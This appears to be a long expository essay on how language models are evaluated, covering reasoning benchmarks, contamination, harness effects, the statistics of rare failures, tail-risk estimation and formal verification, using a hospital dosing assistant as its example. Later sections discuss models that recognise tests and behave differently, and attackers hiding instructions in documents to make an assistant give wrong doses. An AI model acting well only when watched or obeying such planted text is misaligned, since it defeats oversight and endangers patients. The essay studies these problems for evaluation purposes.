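- The questions require reasoning, as opposed to some other ability.
- No shortcut produces the right answers.
- The questions are new to the model.

To conclude from a low score that a model can't reason, a researcher has to assume that its failures come only from a lack of reasoning.

Many benchmarks leave these assumptions unexamined. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions contested. Only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers coding the same papers agreed moderately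 (average kappa 0.52). The review also stops at 2024 and omits benchmarks that AI companies published outside the conferences.

Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems, as a worked example. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics but want more clarity when people interpret it as a test of logical reasoning. A model may reason correctly about a problem and still get it wrong by misreading a sentence or multiplying incorrectly. They suggest letting the model answer with an expression, such as 3 × 17 + 4, and having software calculate the value.

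### Right answers by the wrong route

*Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) describes a shortcut. Each question gives a logical formula and asks whether any combination of true and false values makes it true. A model that tends to answer "yes" can score well without working anything out. If 80 of 100 formulas had a solution, a model that always answered yes would score 80%. The researchers therefore require a model that answers yes to supply the values as well, and software checks them.

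Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, looked for a less obvious shortcut, using a procedure that works only under the usual conditions. They took 11 tasks that models did well and changed one rule in each. In arithmetic, they asked for sums in base nine, where 45 + 36 is 82 instead of 81. In programming, they invented a version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero. In chess, they swapped the knights and bishops before asking whether an opening was legal. A model that had learned a general method should do about as well as on the original tasks.

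GPT-4 and three other models of the time did much worse on the altered tasks, though usually better than chance. A model might also fail because it hadn't understood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added a *comprehension check*. In the arithmetic task, for example, they asked which number comes next in base nine. GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did worse on the altered tasks. Familiarity seemed to matter, since all four models added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11.

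The altered tasks may also be harder in themselves. Base 11 needs an extra digit, and someone who transposes a melody may have to recall it in the original key first. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and don't conclude that the models were only reciting. Models that did better on the ordinary tasks mostly did better on the altered ones too, which suggests that some of the skill carried over.

These models are now old, but Ran and colleagues changed a condition in textbook problems and found that recent models can have the same weakness.

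### Questions the model has seen before

*Contamination* occurs when test questions, or close variants of them, get into a model's training data. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible sign of it in AIME, an annual mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 exams than on the 2024 ones, but models did worse, perhaps because they had seen more of the 2024 problems in training. To guard against contamination, Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some questions secret and adding a *canary string*, a unique marker that helps developers find the test in their data. They also warn that as developers keep whichever methods raise the score on a popular test, their models gradually come to suit that test, even if no question leaks.

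Another method is to generate new questions from old ones. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and filled each with 50 sets of names and numbers, making 50 new versions of the test. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original questions was toward the high end of the model's scores on the new versions, as would be expected from contamination. Each model's scores also varied between versions, by more than 12 points for one model and about 15 for another, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign of fragile reasoning. Occasional random slips would produce a spread at least this large. A model with an 80% chance of getting each question right, whatever the numbers, would typically show a gap of about 18 points between its best and worst scores on 50 sets of 100 questions.

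Mirzadeh and colleagues got their most striking result by adding irrelevant remarks to arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Remarks like this reduced accuracy for every model tested, by up to 65%. The researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns from training, in which such details usually call for subtraction. Schoolchildren may also assume that every number in a problem matters, so a comparison with human reasoning would need children's answers to the same questions.

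*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models on the GSM-Symbolic questions, using a statistical method that accounts for differences between questions. The drop in accuracy from the original questions to the new versions was statistically significant for only eight models. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers, which explained part or all of the drop in several cases. The remaining failures had no single cause, as some models had trouble with arithmetic, others had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to which quantity, and only two seemed to rely purely on learned patterns. A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real, but these results don't support the general conclusion that language models can't reason.

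The hospital could create new questions by inventing a drug and writing a guide page for it. No model could have memorised its maximum dose. The page would still resemble thousands of real ones, so the test would show whether the assistant can use a familiar kind of page to answer questions about an unfamiliar drug.

### What does a failure show?

Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models from early 2025 four kinds of puzzle that they could make steadily larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of *n* discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five discs need 31 and eight need 255. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disc puzzle almost every time, but with eight or more discs its working contained almost no correct solutions. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed,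 the models wrote less working, although most had plenty of their output allowance left. Putting the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a short comment written largely by the AI model Claude Opus. According to The Decoder, an online magazine about AI, Lawsen later described it as a joke filled with errors. The sceptic Gary Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, cites this against people who treated the comment as a refutation. Each of its main points still deserves checking, because their truth doesn't depend on why Lawsen wrote them.

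Some of the River Crossing puzzles that Shojaee and colleagues gave to models had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms that *N* pairs can cross in a boat for *k* people only if *k* is at least 4 or *N* is at most 2*k* − 1. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three with the larger groups, so six or more pairs could not cross, and a model's failure to solve those puzzles is no evidence about its reasoning. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, a puzzle that has an 11-move solution.

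The point about output limits is weaker. Lawsen estimates that a model needs about 10 tokens to write each move. Twelve discs would then take about 41,000 tokens, within the limit of 64,000, and thirteen would take about 82,000. But eight discs need only about 2,600, so the limit can't explain failures there. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that models choose to stop early, citing an output in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making its answer too long. Output limits do cause failures in the experiments with logical formulas, where one model often ran out of space before giving a usable answer.

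The model may also know the method but occasionally slip, and a single wrong move spoils the solution. If a model completes 31 moves 95% of the time and is equally likely to slip at any move, it should complete 255 moves about 66% of the time (0.95 raised to the power 255/31). Claude 3.7 Sonnet did far worse than that, so it must have made more errors per move as the puzzle grew. It may have lost track of the discs, given up, or never learned a method that works at every size.

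The position of the first mistake can help to separate these explanations. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small model, Qwen3-4B, that made 22 correct moves in a seven-disc puzzle and then put disc 5 on top of the smaller disc 3. It made 40 more moves and reported the puzzle solved at move 63, although the solution takes 127 moves. This model had plainly lost track of the discs.

Lawsen also asked several models for a program that would print the moves for 15 discs, and reports very high accuracy from a small number of trials. The models could evidently produce the method in that form. Asking for a program avoids the problem of long outputs, but this program is a standard exercise in programming courses, so it was probably not new to the models and they may have recalled it from training.

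### Tests borrowed from psychology

*Theory of mind* is the ability to keep track of what other people believe and want. Psychologists test it in children with *false-belief tasks*. In one, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. A child who understands her position will say she expects chocolate.

The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave 11 language models tasks of this kind. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks so that the models couldn't have memorised them, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about the same as six-year-old children.

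Tomer Ullman, a cognitive scientist, then made small changes to the tasks that should alter the answer. In one version the bag is transparent, so the character can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 passed many of the original tasks but failed the altered ones. A tester can ask what the character expects to find in each version and interpret the two answers together.

| Ordinary bag | Transparent bag | A likely explanation |
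|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | Popcorn | The model takes account of what she can see |
| Chocolate | Chocolate | The model repeats the answer to the familiar story |
| Popcorn | Popcorn | The model reports the contents and ignores her belief |

The ordinary task can't distinguish models in the first row from those in the second. A model in the first row might still have learned only that the word "transparent" reverses the answer, so the tester would need further variations, such as a character who watched someone fill the bag. A model in the second row might have misread the story. To check for this, *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) starts with a task in which the character's belief is true. If a model fails this task, it has trouble understanding the story, and the tester can learn little about its theory of mind from its other failures.

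Kosinski's 75% was for GPT-4 and Ullman's failures were from the weaker GPT-3.5, so the two results don't contradict each other. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation* also describes later work in which GPT-4 did at least as well as people on indirect requests, false beliefs and misdirection. These successes establish that models can do well on tests designed for people, but not that the tests measure the same ability in models. Kosinski's stories were new, but the format is decades old and psychologists have written about it at length. A language model may well have learned from that literature, which few six-year-olds have read.

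### Performance and competence

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, what someone knows or is able to do, from *performance*, what they do on a particular occasion. A competent person may perform badly because of tiredness, haste or a poor memory. Wu and colleagues use this distinction to suggest that people might also make mistakes in base-nine sums under time pressure but get them right when given enough time.

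The same defence can be made for a model that fails at eight discs, but it can easily excuse any failure, so it is useful only if it leads to a prediction. Someone who attributes the failure to an output or memory limit should say which limit, remove it, and test the model again. Wu and colleagues tried this by giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples of sums in each base. The gap between base ten and most of the other bases narrowed but remained large, which suggests that a shortage of examples wasn't the main cause.

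Good performance can mislead in the opposite direction. A program that stored the answers to all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers would get a perfect score on them, and so would a program that added the digits and carried. A test would need other sums, such as three-digit ones, to tell the two programs apart. When Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 longer sums, its accuracy fell much more slowly in base ten than in the other bases, and they attribute the difference partly to memorisation.

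A test can rule out a particular shortcut by including questions on which the shortcut fails, but it can't show that the model reasons as people do, because a different process might give the same answers to all the questions asked so far.

### The model or the harness?

A *harness* is the software that controls a model's instructions, tools and memory during a test. In ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize foundation, the model has to explore unfamiliar puzzle games and work out their rules. The score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with people, not just on how many games it solves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reported results for that model under two harnesses, at several levels of reasoning effort.

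| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of discarding the oldest part. Astra scored higher with these features and no reasoning effort than without them at maximum effort.

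OpenAI had already complained about the effect of such settings in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It reported that its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games, and 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the company's argument that a benchmark rarely measures a model in isolation.

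Both of Astra's scores are legitimate, but they suit different comparisons. The Standard harness is suitable for comparing models because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises news reports, including its own, that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. There is a case for using the Provider Adapter harness to compare models with people, because the human players could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

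The Decoder quotes the researcher Lawrence Chan, who asks why a discussion of machine intelligence should consider the language model alone when even ordinary chatbots come with tools. The hospital should likewise test the assistant together with the software that finds pages of the guide, because its nurses use the two together. If the supplier later changes how the software stores a conversation, the old score may no longer apply, even though the model is the same.

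At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter harness, Astra took fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. This is strong evidence that it can learn unfamiliar games efficiently. But ARC Prize compared the number of actions, not the rules that people and the model had inferred, and equally efficient players may have inferred different rules. Suppose every example in a grid puzzle recolours the tallest column, which is also always the leftmost. One solver may conclude that the tallest column changes colour, and another that the leftmost does. Both will answer correctly while the tallest column is on the left, but their answers will differ when it is somewhere else.

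One way to find such differences is to ask people and models to state the rule and compare their answers. Astra's notes give some idea of its rules. It recorded the state of a game in its own shorthand, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for planned changes to the game's mechanisms. A comparison would need similar records from the human players, and would have to allow that a stated rule may not be the one the solver used.

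ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has *artificial general intelligence*, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

### Does the process matter if the answers are right?

For many purposes, a model doesn't need to reason as people do. Wu and colleagues say that imitating human intelligence need not be a main goal for language models, and that a model that could do only the ordinary version of a task would still be useful. The hospital, for example, accepts a conventional dose calculator that doesn't think like a pharmacist. A failure rate measured on a random sample of nurses' questions also holds however the model produces its answers, as long as later questions are similar.

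The process matters more when the questions change. Suppose the hospital opens a children's ward, or the guide halves the maximum dose for a common drug. Until the hospital has tested the assistant under the new conditions, any forecast of how well it will do must rely on some idea of how it gets its answers. Pharmacists face the same changes without retaking their exams, but examiners know a great deal about people who pass. Someone who can work out a dose for a 40 kg patient can almost certainly do it for a 43 kg patient. That knowledge is part of what makes the exam valid, and it doesn't automatically apply to a language model that gets the same mark.

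Even here, the hospital needs to know the limits of the assistant's process, as it does with the calculator, but that process doesn't have to resemble a person's. The hospital could therefore ask the supplier to replace "reasons like a pharmacist" with narrower claims, such as that the assistant follows the guide when a maximum changes, or applies the right limit to an invented drug. A tester can check each claim by changing the guide's page and asking the assistant again.

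## Can tests or proofs rule out a rare failure?

The hospital's assistant must never state a dose above the printed maximum. Suppose testers draw 3,000 questions at random from those nurses have typed, run each one once, and find no excessive dose. An assistant that fails on one question in 5,000 would still pass this test more often than not.

### What a clean test establishes

If the assistant has a chance *p* of failing on each trial and the trials are independent, it passes *n* trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester can then ask how large *p* could be before a clean result became surprising. If "surprising" means a chance below 5%, the limit comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05:

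*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The approximation holds because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small. The last column of the table assumes that the supplier's hospitals together send 100,000 questions a day.

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Excessive doses a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
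| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 every ten days |

The true rate may be far below the limit, or zero, but the test can't show that. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) therefore asks for about 4,600 clean trials to support a failure rate of one in a thousand, and 46,000 for one in ten thousand. Engineers ran a test of about 46,000 trials on the software that protects Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor.

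One excessive dose among the 3,000 answers would raise the 95% limit from 0.1% to about 0.16%. The supplier might correct the fault and argue that the failure should no longer count. Littlewood objects that a correction can introduce a new fault, so it is safer to treat the corrected program as new and count only the trials since the last change. The objection is stronger for a language model because the correction may be an extra sentence in the system prompt or another round of fine-tuning, and either can alter the answer to any question, including the 2,999 that the assistant got right.

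### Why ten runs of 300 questions are not 3,000 trials

The testers could save a pharmacist's time by writing 300 questions and running each ten times. If every question had the same small chance of failure on every run, the 3,000 clean answers would support a limit of 0.1%. But suppose the assistant always gives an excessive dose on 1% of questions and never on the rest. A random set of 300 questions misses all the bad ones with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The nine extra runs of each question don't reduce that chance, so the limit is 3/300, or 1%.

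Real assistants fall somewhere between these cases, and a clean result doesn't show where. Without further assumptions, the testers can claim only the 1%. Running 3,000 different questions once each avoids the problem. The questions may still differ in their chance of failure, but each random draw has the same average chance, and the draws are independent. Repeated runs are useful for other purposes, such as estimating how often the assistant fails on one important question.

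### The classical case against testing for very low rates

Engineers building software for aircraft and reactors faced the same arithmetic with much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that, if failures arrive at a constant rate, someone testing one such system would wait about ten billion hours on average to see a failure.

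| Copies running at once | Expected wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of such expensive systems, and that an estimate based on one failure would be very imprecise anyway.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning. Someone who begins with no information about the failure rate, and then sees *t*₀ hours without a failure, should give the system a probability of

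*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

of surviving a further *t* hours. When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half. A thousand clean hours justify even odds on the next thousand, and even odds on a billion hours would take a billion hours of testing.

Engineers have some information before testing begins, such as the supplier's track record, its development process and perhaps a design that has worked elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini accept this evidence but show that it usually adds little. To claim a median time to failure of a million hours after a thousand hours of testing, an engineer must already believe before the test that the median is roughly a million hours. If a development method has met its target in all *n* of its previous uses, the chance that it will do so again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), again assuming no prior information. Ten successes out of ten therefore leave an 8% chance that the eleventh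 product will miss its target, and this assumes that the eleventh resembles the other ten. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing measure of similarity between software products, and a newly trained model may differ from its predecessor in ways that its developer hasn't noticed.

Another reply is to build several versions and let them vote. In the conference version of their argument, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991), Butler and Finelli consider three programs that each fail once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, two programs fail on the same run only about three times in a trillion, and a system that runs once a second has about one chance in a hundred million of failing in an hour. If they aren't independent, that chance could be anything from zero to about one in a hundred. To confirm the one-in-a-hundred-million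 figure, a tester would have to measure how often two programs fail together, which is as rare as the event she was trying to avoid measuring. Three language models voting on a dose would face the same difficulty, and Wang's finding that current models tend to struggle with the same questions is a reason to expect shared failures.

These arguments apply with less force to a medicines assistant than to a flight controller. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with ten inputs a second would need 1.14 million years of testing, while one with a single input a day would need about 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. A supplier can also shorten testing by running many copies of a model at once. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini note that fast computers have made very large simulated tests feasible. They also reject the common reading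 of their earlier paper as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in ten thousand, because the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

But they add that once a test is large enough, doubts about the test software and the oracle matter more than the number of trials. The assistant's test reaches that size early. A supplier could generate three million answers, but a pharmacist who spent a minute on each would need 50,000 hours, nearly thirty working years. An automatic judge is faster, and if it misses a random tenth of the excessive doses, the limit rises only from 3/*n* to about 3.3/*n*. But if it always misses excessive doses expressed as a number of tablets, three million answers with no failures found provide no evidence about those doses.

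### Estimating a failure too rare to appear

A pass or fail result leaves out much of what a language model did, but a tester with access to the model's token probabilities can sometimes estimate the chance of a failure that never occurred in the test. Several groups have tried this since 2024.

Low but real probabilities of failure seem to be common. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests from a standard safety test. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Some of the increase may come from errors by the model that judged the answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer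 in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests even if every answer were harmless.

To avoid drawing 10,000 samples every time, Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They sample from an altered copy of the model that produces the failure often, then correct for the alteration. If *p*(*x*) is the original model's probability of writing answer *x*, *q*(*x*) is the altered copy's, and *h*(*x*) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, then

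failure rate = average of *h*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over answers from the altered copy

Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the altered copy contain an excessive dose, and the ratio *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) for those answers averages 1/2,000. The estimated failure rate is then 0.2 × 1/2,000, or one in ten thousand. Ordinary sampling would produce about one such failure in 10,000 answers. Angell and colleagues report that their method used 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling and gave matching estimates.

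The method assumes the altered copy can produce every failure the original can. If the copy often produces one kind of excessive dose but almost never produces another, 500 samples will probably miss the second kind and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also applies to only one prompt. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a low estimate for one nurse's question is poor evidence about the same question worded differently by a colleague.

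*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, without using an altered copy. The software generates many answers in parallel, pausing at intervals to allocate more samples to the partial answers that look most likely to end in the failure, judging by the model's internal values. It weights each partial answer so that the extra sampling doesn't inflate the estimate. If the internal values give no early sign of the failure, the method loses its advantage over ordinary sampling.

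### Rare inputs

In these experiments the prompt is fixed and the answer varies, but a model can also be dangerous because a few unusual prompts make it fail every time. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem in transformers with one, two and four layers, far smaller than any commercial model. They fed the models random strings of tokens, such as unconnected English words, and estimated how often a chosen token would become the model's top choice. The true frequencies, measured on more than four billion random inputs, were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was limited to 65,536 runs of the model, so plain sampling would nearly always have given an estimate of zero.

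One type of method used importance sampling on the inputs, searching for strings that made the model more likely to produce the chosen token. The other type recorded the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extrapolated to more extreme values, without searching for such strings. The more elaborate version of this second type split the values from each input into two parts and combined every first part with every second part, which turned 65,536 real cases into about four billion artificial ones. This is valid only if the two parts vary independently.

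Both types of method gave better estimates than plain sampling, and importance sampling gave the best. However, importance sampling is likely to return an estimate of zero if its search never finds a triggering input, which is a dangerous error in a safety test. Extrapolation can't fail in that way, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the splitting procedure guarantees only that the two parts are uncorrelated, not that they are independent, so the estimate may be biased. Wu and Hilton also needed exact definitions of the input distribution and the failure, and "the answer would harm a patient" is not exact in the way that "the top token is *t*" is.

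### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address a problem closer to the hospital's. For every question in a test of a few hundred, including those whose answers looked fine, they estimate the *elicitation probability*, which is the chance that the question produces the unwanted behaviour. They then use these estimates to forecast the highest elicitation probability among tens of thousands of questions.

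The forecast relies on a regularity in the largest of these probabilities. Suppose the worst question in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same fraction with each further tenfold increase, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The worst question in 100,000 would then have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%. In the researchers' notation, each question has a score

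*ψ* = −log(−log *p*)

and the logarithm of the share of questions that exceed a given score falls along a straight line as the score rises. They fit the line to the ten highest scores. A branch of statistics called *extreme value theory* predicts such a line for many distributions, though not for all.

Most of the tests concerned requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the chance of success of the worst request among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time, and 72% of the time across all combinations of test size and deployment size. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer still learns far more from an estimate that the worst request probably has a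 2% chance of success, within that margin, than from seeing 900 refusals.

The assumptions are demanding. The ten highest scores have to represent the extreme end of the distribution of scores, although a different sample of 900 requests would have produced a different ten. The test questions also have to come from the same distribution as the questions asked in deployment. The largest deployment in the experiments was a thousand times the size of the test, while a popular model answers billions of requests. For efficiency, Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which leaves out every other way of giving the same information.

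### Agents that try again

For some dangers, the rare event is a success, such as an agent completing a long harmful task. To assess whether an agent could do this, testers often divide the task into milestones, start the agent at each one, and record whether it reaches the next. In tests of this kind published by Phuong and colleagues in 2024, two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten unaided attempts at each of four milestones.

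*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that what such a record proves depends on what happens after a failure. If each milestone has the same small chance *p* of success and every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, an agent with *B* attempts completes four milestones with probability about *Bp*⁴. If the agent keeps its progress, the probability is about (*Bp*)⁴/24, which grows much faster with *B*.

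After forty failures in a row, *p* could still be as high as 1 − 0.025^(1/40), or 8.8%, at 97.5% confidence. This is the zero-failure formula again, with a stricter confidence level. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues then calculate how many attempts the agent could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. The same forty results give a limit of 169 attempts (185 with a computer-assisted proof) if the agent has to start again after each failure, but only 10 if it keeps its progress.

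Both figures depend on the *transport assumption*, which the test doesn't check. It holds that in real use, whatever has happened before, the agent's chance of passing a milestone is never higher than it was when the testers placed it there. The assumption fails if the agent learns from its mistakes, or if the attempts share a hidden cause, as when an agent either has a needed password or doesn't. The calculation also doesn't cover an agent that finds a route to the goal that skips a milestone.

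### When tests differ from use

All of these methods extrapolate from tests to use, so they work only if the test conditions resemble the conditions of use. Littlewood describes reliability as a property of a program in a particular environment, and says that a program's reliability in one environment can't be calculated from tests in another. The software at Sizewell B was tested intensively before the regulator approved it, but the tests did not match the demands that the reactor would make on it, so the engineers could not derive a failure rate from them.

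The operational profile can also change after the test. Suppose a particular phrase makes the assistant state an excessive dose every time, and one question in ten million contains it. A test of three million questions would probably find no failures. Then a supplier of patient-record software adds a button that pastes the phrase into the assistant, and 1% of questions now contain it. The failure rate rises a hundred-thousandfold although the model hasn't changed. Testers can reduce this risk by drawing fresh samples from current questions, but those samples only cover questions that users have already asked.

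Deliberate misuse is harder to rule out because the attacker chooses the input. Someone who wants the assistant to state a wrong dose, perhaps by hiding an instruction in a document it will read, can try variations until one works and then use it repeatedly. A failure rate measured on nurses' questions therefore puts no limit on how often she succeeds. Jones and colleagues sampled their harmful requests from a fixed distribution and note that real adversaries may adapt to the model. Testers can imitate an attacker by searching for inputs that cause failures. Finding one proves that a failure exists, but finding none doesn't rule out failures that a different search or a larger budget might find.

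A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*, and behave differently. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI systems, reported that the measured rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. They measured it from the model's written reasoning, so the figures exclude any cases where the model recognised a test but didn't mention it there.

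How much this weakens a clean result depends on which tests the model recognises. Suppose it recognises a random 20.6% of the hospital's 3,000 questions and always behaves well on those. The other 2,382 still count, and the upper limit rises only from 0.1% to 0.13%. But recognition is unlikely to be random, because a question written to provoke a dangerous answer often looks more contrived than an ordinary question about paracetamol. If the model recognises exactly the questions on which it would otherwise have failed, the clean result provides no evidence about those failures, however many questions the testers ask. Replaying real questions from the wards makes recognition harder, but it doesn't help with situations that are too rare or too dangerous to have occurred yet.

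### What a proof guarantees

*Neural-network verification* means trying to prove that a trained network's output meets a given condition for every input in a specified set, rather than testing a sample of inputs. If the proof succeeds, the result holds no matter how often each input occurs or who chose it.

A common technique is *bound propagation*, which calculates the range of values that each neuron can take, layer by layer. Consider a network with one input *x* between −1 and 1 and two neurons. Each neuron applies the *ReLU* function, which replaces negative numbers with zero:

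*a* = ReLU(*x*)  *b* = ReLU(−*x*)  output = *a* + *b*

Suppose the tester wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron can take values from 0 to 1, so adding the two ranges gives an output between 0 and 2, and the proof fails. But the output never exceeds 1, because *b* is zero when *x* is positive and *a* is zero when *x* is negative. Adding the ranges gives too high a limit because it allows both neurons to be large at once.

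A better method bounds each neuron by a straight line in *x* instead of by a number. Between −1 and 1, *a* is never more than (1 + *x*)/2 and *b* is never more than (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the two lines cancels *x* and gives an upper bound of exactly 1, which proves the condition. The verifier can also prove it by treating positive and negative values of *x* as separate cases. But each neuron that may be on or off can double the number of cases, so a network with a thousand such neurons could have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cases. Verifiers therefore rely mostly on approximate bounds, whose errors tend to accumulate through the layers. A failed proof may mean that the condition is false or only that the bounds were too loose.

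Verifiers have handled some fairly large image classifiers. Since 2022, the problems in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification software, have included VGG-16, a network with about 138 million parameters. The task is typically to prove that small changes to the pixels of one given image don't change its label. Transformers are harder to verify because attention multiplies computed values together. In *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021) worked with small models that rate the sentiment of a sentence, and proved that no replacement of its words with listed synonyms would change the rating. A proof like this would settle the hospital's worry about rewording, but only for the sentences and synonyms it covers, and only for a model that chooses between two labels. A medicines assistant writes open-ended text in response to any question,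 and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ possible questions of ten tokens.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

For a very small model, testing every possible input gives a complete proof of its behavior. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs. They trained small transformers to output the largest number in a list. There are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, and a brute-force proof runs the model on all of them.

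A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the model works. Gross and colleagues studied models that find the largest number in a list by paying most attention to it and copying it to the output. If a proof shows from the weights that a larger number always attracts much more attention than a smaller one, it can cover many lists at once. They wrote 102 proof strategies, each of which guarantees a minimum for the model's accuracy over all lists. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy, but the loss was smaller when the proof relied on a more faithful account of the mechanism.

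This makes proof a demanding test of an explanation, since a wrong or incomplete explanation gives a weak guarantee. A proof also has to allow for the worst combination of the small irregularities in the weights that the explanation left out. In a larger model with more layers, these allowances could easily make the guarantee too weak to be useful. The proof also guarantees only a minimum accuracy, so a model with a proven accuracy of 99% may still fail on 1% of its inputs.

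### Proving the wrong thing

Even with unlimited computing power, the hospital would still have to specify what to prove. A verifier needs a condition on tokens or numbers. "The label stays the same" is such a condition, but "the answer is correct" and "the answer is harmless" are not, because nobody has defined them for every possible text. A tester could use a judge model as the definition and try to prove that the judge accepts every answer. But the proof would not rule out inputs for which the judge mistakenly accepts an incorrect or harmful answer.

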